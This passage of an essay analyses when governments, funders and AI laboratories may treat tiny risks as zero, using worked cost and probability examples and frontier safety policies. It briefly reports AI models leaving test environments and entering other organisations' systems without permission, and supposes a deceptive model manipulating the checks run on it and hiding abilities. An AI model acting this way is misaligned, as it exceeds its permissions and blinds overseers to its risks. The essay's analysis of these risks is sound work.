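An institution also has more dangers to consider, since a government has to deal with those facing everyone in the country, while a family can concentrate on its own. Rethink Priorities warns that people who don't ignore improbable events may find too many of them important, and this problem grows with an actor's responsibilities.

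Suppose people report 100,000 possible dangers to a government, and 100 of them deserve action. A quick screening test flags 90 of the 100, but it also flags 1% of the rest, or about 1,000 false alarms. At $1 million per study, investigating everything the test flags would cost over $1 billion, and only about one study in 12 would find a danger that deserved action. A household with ten worries, one of them serious, could expect about nine in ten of its alarms to be real if it used an equally accurate test.

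The government in this example rounds down less than the household in that it considers far more dangers, but it also ignores a much larger share of the ones it hears about, which is a way of rounding down more. A lower cutoff would probably make false alarms more common, because more of the dangers on the list would be far-fetched.

Some of the reports may be dishonest. Pascal had little money to lose, but a funder with billions of dollars is a much more attractive target. If it promises to investigate any claim that millions of lives are at stake, people have a reason to invent such claims or exaggerate sincere ones.

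Suppose each $1 million study encourages, on average, half a new worthless claim that is convincing enough to need its own study. Those studies encourage more claims, so the full cost of the first one is

$1 million × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = $2 million

If each study encouraged 0.9 new claims instead, the full cost would be $10 million, and the institution's cutoff would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. If each encouraged one or more, the institution would never run out of claims to study. So a wealthy institution can have a good reason to refuse claims that would be worth studying in secret.

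A large funder doesn't have to refuse every request to study an improbable danger. It could search for dangers itself, so that people gain less by inventing them, or ask for independent evidence before paying for a study. NASA's asteroid surveys, for example, don't depend on anyone persuading NASA that a particular asteroid is dangerous. Both methods work better for dangers that leave physical traces than for those only a few experts can assess.

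### Biased incentives

The argument from resources assumes that people use extra analysis to find the right answer, but officials may have other aims. Adler describes how they can form their own idea of the public interest from their education and their agency's culture. They also have reasons to help the companies they regulate, because those companies can influence the agency directly or through the politicians who oversee it.

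Some legal scholars oppose cost-benefit analysis because they think officials can too easily adjust it to get the result they want. They think a simpler rule would give officials less freedom to do this. If they are right, large institutions may have a reason to use cutoffs that doesn't apply to private individuals. A householder deciding about her own boiler doesn't need such a rule, because she has little reason to favour the boiler industry over herself.

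Adler doubts that cutoffs would restrain officials much. Words such as "highly unlikely" leave officials plenty of room for interpretation, and he knows of no good evidence that the risk assessments behind numerical cutoffs are harder to manipulate than cost-benefit analyses. But his doubts also count against giving officials more analysis and trusting them to ignore fewer small probabilities.

Suppose the true probability of a disaster is one in 10,000, and an agency may ignore probabilities below one in 100,000. The agency estimates the probability by multiplying five quantities, and for each one experts would accept any value between half and double the true figure. An official who always chooses the lowest acceptable value will divide the estimate by 2⁵, or 32, to get one in 320,000, so the agency can ignore the disaster. An official who wants a bigger budget can choose the highest values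 and report a probability of about one in 310.

Lowering the cutoff to one in a million would stop the first official from hiding the disaster. But a richer agency might also build a more detailed model. If that model had ten such quantities, the official could divide the estimate by 1,024 and report about one in 10 million, which is still below the cutoff. The extra detail might make an honest estimate more accurate, but it also gives a dishonest official more choices to exploit. To benefit from a larger budget, an agency may therefore have to spend some of it on reviewers independent of the agency and the companies it regulates.

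## What does this mean for funders, governments and laboratories facing AI risk?

Few people who study AI catastrophe think it is so unlikely that a cutoff would exclude it. In a forecasting tournament that Ezra Karger and colleagues ran in 2022, the median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of predicting ordinary events, gave it about 0.4%. Both groups answered before ChatGPT came out, so their estimates may be out of date. Even 0.4% is about 40 times Buffon's cutoff of one in 10,000, which is a high cutoff by the standards of this debate.

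In *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, Gregory Lewis disagrees with people who put a risk at about one in 1,000 and conclude that working on it would mean falling for Pascal's wager. If a danger is ten times less likely than someone thought, work on it is ten times less promising, other things being equal, but that doesn't justify dismissing the work without doing the calculation.

Tiny probabilities are more likely to arise when someone estimates the effect of a single action. Suppose there is a one-in-100 chance of an AI catastrophe, a one-in-10 chance that it would involve an engineered virus, and a one-in-1,000 chance that a new rule for laboratories selling DNA would stop such a catastrophe. The chance that the rule averts a catastrophe is then one in a million. Each of the three probabilities is above a cutoff of one in 10,000, but their product is far below it.

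A government would consider the rule only if it applied this cutoff to the probability of the catastrophe rather than to the rule's effect on that probability. If saving everyone alive is worth $80 quadrillion, as in the missile example, the rule is worth $80 billion. So anyone who treats tiny probabilities as zero when assessing AI risk has to decide which probability the cutoff applies to.

### One-in-a-million risks that people already act on

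Airlines put a lot of effort into preparing for very unlikely events. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and Lewis estimates that engine failure causes a fatal crash in fewer than one in a million flights. Airliners can fly and land on one engine, and pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each take-off. A pilot who skipped this training would probably never crash as a result, but few people think it is a waste of time.

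Lewis therefore suggests that nobody should dismiss a risk of one in a million or more as Pascal's mugging. He intends this threshold to be cautious, and allows that different rules might apply at one in 10⁶⁰. He puts the chance of a "planet killer" asteroid hitting the Earth at between one in a million and one in 10 million per century, which is near his threshold, and thinks most people are glad that someone is watching for such asteroids.

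These examples show only what people do, and people may be too cautious. Lewis replies that any excessive precautions are a mistake because they cost more than they are worth, not because the probabilities are too small to consider. Monton could reject this reply, but to object to the pilots' training he would have to set his cutoff above one in a million, and his actual cutoff is far lower.

Lewis also admits that his threshold depends on how people divide up a risk. He roughly estimates that crossing a road without looking carries an eight-in-a-million chance of injury. Doing this once a day for 70 years would carry about an 18% chance of being hit at least once. He suggests taking a risk seriously if its probability reaches one in a million under at least one reasonable way of dividing it. By that standard, a laboratory that will skip a safety check in every run shouldn't dismiss the check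 because it matters in only one run out of a billion.

Several readers who commented on Lewis's essay pointed out a weakness in the comparison with flying. Airlines have records of millions of flights, while someone estimating whether a year of AI safety research will prevent a catastrophe has to multiply guesses together. If each of five guesses could be ten times too high or too low, the answer could be wrong by a factor of 100,000 in either direction. Lewis accepts that this uncertainty matters but would include it in the estimate. Under this approach, a person who finds the idea of AI catastrophe outlandish could cut the probability by several orders of magnitude, but should then act on the lower figure instead of ignoring it.

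### Large funders and small donors

One donation makes only a tiny difference to a global risk. In 2017, Benjamin Todd, who advises people on careers that do good, guessed that spending $100 billion could cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. If every dollar does the same amount of good, the effect of a gift depends on its size:

| Gift | Chance that it prevents extinction |
|---|---|
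| $3,500 | about 1 in 3 billion |
| $100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| $10 million | 1 in a million |
| $1 billion | 1 in 10,000 |

A donor who ignores probabilities below one in 100 million would treat gifts under $100,000 as worthless but not larger ones, even though each dollar does the same good. A thousand people giving $3,500 each would achieve as much as one person giving $3.5 million, but only the $3.5 million gift would count. Donors' limited time can't explain this difference, because once someone has estimated a probability, counting it takes no longer if it is small.

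GiveWell has found health charities that can save a life for about $3,500. By Todd's guess, spending the same amount on reducing extinction risk would save about 2.8 lives in expectation, counting only people alive today, which makes it nearly three times as good. If Todd was ten times too optimistic, it would look about a quarter as good. A donor with $3,500 can reasonably skip making her own estimate, since it would take months, but a funder with $1 billion can pay a team to try.

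Rethink Priorities built a tool that suggests how to divide a budget between causes. Donors can choose among several decision theories in the tool, including one that rounds tiny probabilities down to zero. One practical reason to choose rounding down is that the most uncertain projects often have the highest expected value, because a small chance of an enormous benefit raises the average. A donor who always picks the project with the highest expected value may therefore favor projects because they are hard to assess.

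Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, has suggested a different answer to the same problem, which is to adjust such estimates towards what is normal for similar projects rather than take them literally. Suppose most projects are within a factor of ten of the typical one. An analyst estimates that a new project is a million times as good as typical, but the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000. On a standard model, in which the spread of projects and the error in the estimate are both bell curves on a scale of powers of ten, the estimate gets one tenth of the weight. The donor's median estimate is then that the project is 10⁰·⁶, or about four, times as good as typical.

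If research reduced the likely error from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of ten without changing the estimate, the estimate would get half the weight, and the donor's middle estimate would rise to 1,000 times as good as typical. Large funders therefore have a reason to discount long shots less than small donors do, as long as their research has made their estimates more accurate. This is an inference from Karnofsky's method, since he was not writing about cutoffs for actors of different sizes. Unlike rounding down to zero, his method always gives the estimate some weight.

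In a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving", Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was open to funding work with more than a 90% chance of failure if the expected value was high enough. But a 10% chance of success is far higher than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging. A grant might have a 10% chance of producing a useful safety technique and still have only a one-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe. A funder that accepts frequent failure still has to decide how to treat the one-in-a-million chance.

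Another comment on Lewis's essay describes a case where limited time does seem to justify a low estimate. Someone says that a disaster has a 1% chance of happening. After a critic argues against this for a minute, the chance looks more like 0.1%, and after another minute, 0.01%. The critic has five more arguments of the same quality but no time to give them. If each lowered the estimate tenfold, it would end up at one in a billion. A listener who runs out of time should act on the probability she expects she would reach after hearing every argument.

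A small donor can reasonably use this shortcut when a new cause looks weaker the longer she thinks about it. A large funder has less excuse, because it can pay someone to hear the other five arguments. Some of them may be wrong or repeat a point from the first two.

### What governments screen out

Britain's National Risk Register is a public list of emergencies the government prepares for. For each danger, officials set aside highly unlikely versions, which is a form of rounding down, and describe the worst plausible one that remains, called the reasonable worst-case scenario. In the 2023 edition, they sorted scenarios into five bands of likelihood, the lowest for anything below 0.2%, and judged the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years. They mentioned AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term problem, but did not include it among the scored emergencies.

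Human extinction from AI would look unimportant on this scale even if officials accepted the forecasters' figures. The experts' 3%, spread evenly over about 75 years, is 0.2% in any five years, and the superforecasters' 0.4% is less than 0.03%. The top band for deaths starts at just over 1,000, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people would get the same score for deaths as one that killed everyone. Under Tarsney's permissive view, an ideal agent may limit how much any outcome can matter, but she must still prefer 2,000 deaths to 8 billion.

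Officials who have to compare about 90 dangers in limited time have good reason to use a simple chart. But limited time doesn't justify stopping the scale at 1,000 deaths, because adding a few higher bands would take almost no work. This criticism applies only to the chart, since the government also studies AI in other ways.

A 2022 US law requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess global catastrophic risks. RAND published an assessment for them in 2024 that covered AI alongside asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war. The government also tests some AI systems directly. In May 2026 the Department of Commerce announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

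Outsiders can't easily tell which risks these tests leave out. In August the White House took several AI companies through a framework for evaluating new models but declined to publish it (Fortune, 2026). The framework is voluntary, and the executive order behind it rules out compulsory licences for new models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". It may be justified, since a detailed list of tests could help someone get around them. But it also stops state governments, insurers and smaller countries from reusing the work, and such reuse is one of the main ways a large actor's analysis helps everyone else round fewer small probabilities down to zero.

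The cost of thinking excuses very little when a government could do something about a danger to everyone. Suppose a study costs $10 million and would avert a tenth of an expected loss of up to $80 quadrillion. The formula from the boiler example gives a cutoff of

$10 million ÷ (0.1 × $80 quadrillion) = 1 in 800 million

A larger research budget would hardly help when probabilities are this low, because nobody has evidence good enough to distinguish a one-in-800-million route to disaster from one ten times less likely. A government can reasonably decline to study a danger because it can't learn more about it, or because someone may have made it up, but it can't say that it lacks the money.

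### What laboratories choose to track

Companies that build the most capable AI models write their own rules about which dangers to test for. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published such policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The policies of these three companies each narrow the list of dangers in some way, though none depends on a single numerical cutoff.

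OpenAI set five conditions in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A danger has to be plausible, meaning someone can identify how the model's abilities would lead to severe harm. OpenAI has to be able to measure those abilities. The harm has to be severe, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has to be something people couldn't already cause with the tools of 2021. It also has to be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

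A danger is "plausible" here if there is an explanation of how it could happen, even if it doesn't reach a particular probability. Ord and colleagues used a similar test to distinguish the possible dangers of particle colliders from those of dropped pencils. The condition is easy to apply because staff don't have to decide whether a danger has a one-in-1,000 or a one-in-a-million chance of happening before they study it. But they can still miss a danger that nobody has thought of, and no amount of money guarantees that someone will think of it.

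Requiring a danger to be measurable is harder to defend as a way of saving effort. A danger is no less likely or serious because nobody can measure it, and an organisation with a large research budget is unusually well placed to develop a test. It still makes sense to base firm commitments on existing tests, since only those can give warning. OpenAI partly allows for unmeasured dangers by keeping a separate list for further research, which includes models that deliberately hide their abilities.

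In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and works out which abilities a model would need for each. This focus saves work, but the other paths could matter more in total. Suppose there are ten main paths, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to disaster, and 1,000 minor ones, each with a one-in-50,000 chance. Together, the main paths carry about a 1% chance of disaster and the minor ones about 2%. Studying 1,000 paths separately might be hopeless, but a safeguard such as better security for the model could block many of them at once.

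Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also focuses protection against new biological and chemical weapons on the "most likely vectors". Its rule for AI systems that might act against their developers is more gradual. The rule applies once it is "plausible" that such systems could carry out sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. At first, Anthropic thinks a developer may need only a fairly simple argument for safety, such as that the systems aren't capable enough to do this. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer needs more evidence, such as tests of whether a model tends to deceive people and monitoring of what it does inside the company.

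Anthropic's approach resembles the low-effort screening test that Adler describes, except that the test is repeated. It also uses limited time better than a fixed cutoff would, because the company does little work on remote dangers but keeps checking whether they are still remote. This comparison is an inference, since Anthropic doesn't discuss rounding down in these terms.

The grades from this process are usually words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed as "very unlikely". (A misaligned model has goals or habits its developers didn't want.) Readers might take "very unlikely" to mean anything from one in 50 to one in a million. An airline wouldn't accept a one-in-50 chance of a crash, so a reader who treats "very unlikely" as "negligible" may be ignoring a probability that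 isn't tiny.

### When the laboratory creates the risk

The probability of an AI disaster depends on what laboratories do, whereas astronomers who ignore an asteroid don't make it more likely to hit the Earth. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, thinks that developers and governments can change the size of the risk. He rejects the idea that building AI is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

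If he is right, rounding a small risk down to zero can make it larger. Suppose a laboratory's safeguards reduce the chance of a disaster from one in 1,000 to one in a million. With a cutoff of one in 100,000, the laboratory could ignore the danger and stop paying for the safeguards, but then the chance would return to one in 1,000. A laboratory that uses a cutoff should therefore apply it to the risk without the safeguards when deciding whether to keep them.

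Safeguards can also fail without anyone deciding to drop them. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic found that its filters against help with biological weapons had been off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors. The company revised its February conclusion about its risks. Contractors are probably much less dangerous than the general public. But with so many exchanges, a laboratory can't look at each one alone. If only one in a million had been dangerous, there would have been 133 dangerous exchanges.

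A laboratory also profits if it judges a risk to be small. Suppose a test costs $1 million and would avert a tenth of the expected loss from a disaster that would kill a million people. At $10 million per life, the loss is $10 trillion, so the test is worth running at any probability above one in a million. But the company's owners can lose only what the company is worth. If that is $500 billion, the test is worth its cost to them only at probabilities above one in 50,000.

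The conflict is larger if acting on the result would delay a product. Suppose the disaster has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening, and the company could prevent it with a delay that costs $1 billion. The owners' expected loss from the disaster is only $500 million, so they would do better to release the product without the delay. The expected loss to everyone together is $10 billion, so the delay is well worth it overall. The owners' reason for ignoring the disaster isn't to save time and effort in deciding, so the heuristic defence doesn't apply.

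Companies don't always follow this incentive. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). One company's pause is weak evidence about what it or its competitors will do next time, especially if a long delay starts to threaten the business.

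Competition gives laboratories another reason to discount what they can achieve. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first safety policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now argues that if one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It still recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, but won't promise to follow them alone.

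This is partly the problem of the billion missiles. If five laboratories each decide that their own restraint would barely change the total risk, none of them will hold back, even though restraint by all five could reduce the risk a great deal. But Anthropic's argument involves more than rounding down, because a careful laboratory that drops out could leave the field to careless ones, whereas a missile that misses does no harm. Kosonen's proposal to assess everyone's choices together therefore works best when the laboratories can make an agreement. Anthropic has made some promises that apply only when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

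### Evidence that only the laboratories hold

Laboratories can see early signs of trouble that nobody else can. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents of their own (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). None of these was a catastrophe, but such incidents can show early on whether a risk estimate is too low. After incidents of this kind, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk that its models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low" (SC Media, *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering*, 2026).

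A member of the public may be unable to tell a one-in-1,000 danger from a one-in-a-million one because the useful records are inside a company. A company that hasn't looked at its own records can't use poor evidence as an excuse. A government is somewhere in between, because it can ask for the records. In October 2026, a US government task force on AI told laboratories to report incidents (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

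SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed to outside audits in an accord they signed with the White House in September 2026. Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that each company will form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. The companies also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for an independent committee of each board to review compliance by the same date.

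Because the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has some reason to report a low risk, though less than the company does. The commitments are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline. Fifteen companies made earlier voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. Researchers scored all sixteen on these commitments, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

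The auditors' task may also be too narrow to catch the mistakes that rounding down causes. Mascellino explains that under the accord, a company's controls should cover risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems unexpectedly. The auditor then assesses whether the controls are working. An auditor could do this perfectly without asking whether the company was right to leave out some other danger. It would help if companies also had to show auditors which dangers they had considered and dropped, and why. That suggestion follows from the argument about cutoffs and is not part of the accord.

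Anthropic's own rules go a little further. Since April 2026, they have let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers (Anthropic 2026). This makes it harder for managers to choose a friendly reviewer, but it doesn't make up for any evidence the company failed to collect.

### When AI makes analysis cheaper

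AI tools could make many of these studies much cheaper. They already forecast ordinary events about as well as the best human forecasters, and laboratories are starting to use them to assess their own risks. Under its current policy, Anthropic plans to keep records of all its critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. Its August 2026 risk report includes a review by Claude, its own model, of the company's assessment.

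If analysis took fewer resources for everyone by the same proportion, individuals and institutions would all have reason to round down less, but the ratio between their cutoffs would stay the same. In the earlier examples, the cutoff was one in 2,000 for a householder with an old boiler and one in 100,000, or 50 times lower, for an institution studying a disaster. If AI reduced the resources each needed for analysis a hundredfold, the cutoffs would be one in 200,000 and one in 10 million, still 50 times apart.

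The gap would narrow if AI helped the householder more than the institution, which might happen because the institution already has specialists. If an AI system cut the cost of the householder's research from $50 to $1, but the cost of the institution's study only from $1 million to $500,000, the householder's cutoff would be one in 100,000 and the institution's would be one in 200,000. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how AI changes the costs for either.

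Easier analysis doesn't give a householder influence over what an AI company does, or access to the company's records. Someone with no influence over a danger still has little reason to study it, even if studying it takes almost no effort. An institution's leaders also have no more time than before. So AI could remove much of the difference between householders and institutions that comes from the effort of research, while leaving the differences in influence and evidence as large as ever.

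The savings also depend on whether people can trust the AI system. If the laboratory, the auditor and the government all ask similar models, they may all make the same mistake and treat their agreement as confirmation. Anthropic warns of a more serious problem once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, because a deceptive system could manipulate the evidence. Suppose there is a one-in-100 chance that a model is dangerous, and the laboratory's checks miss one dangerous model in 100. The chance that the model is dangerous and the checks miss it is then one in 10,000. If the model helps run the checks and can hide the danger half the time, that chance rises to about one in 200.

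Cheaper analysis may also help people who invent dangers. In the earlier example, a government received 100,000 reports of possible dangers, of which 100 deserved action, and spent about $1 billion to find 90 of them. Suppose AI cuts the cost of each study from $1 million to $100,000 but also lets people produce ten times as many reports, with no more real dangers among them. If the screening test hasn't improved, the government will do about 10,000 studies instead of 1,000. It will still spend about $1 billion and find the same 90 dangers.
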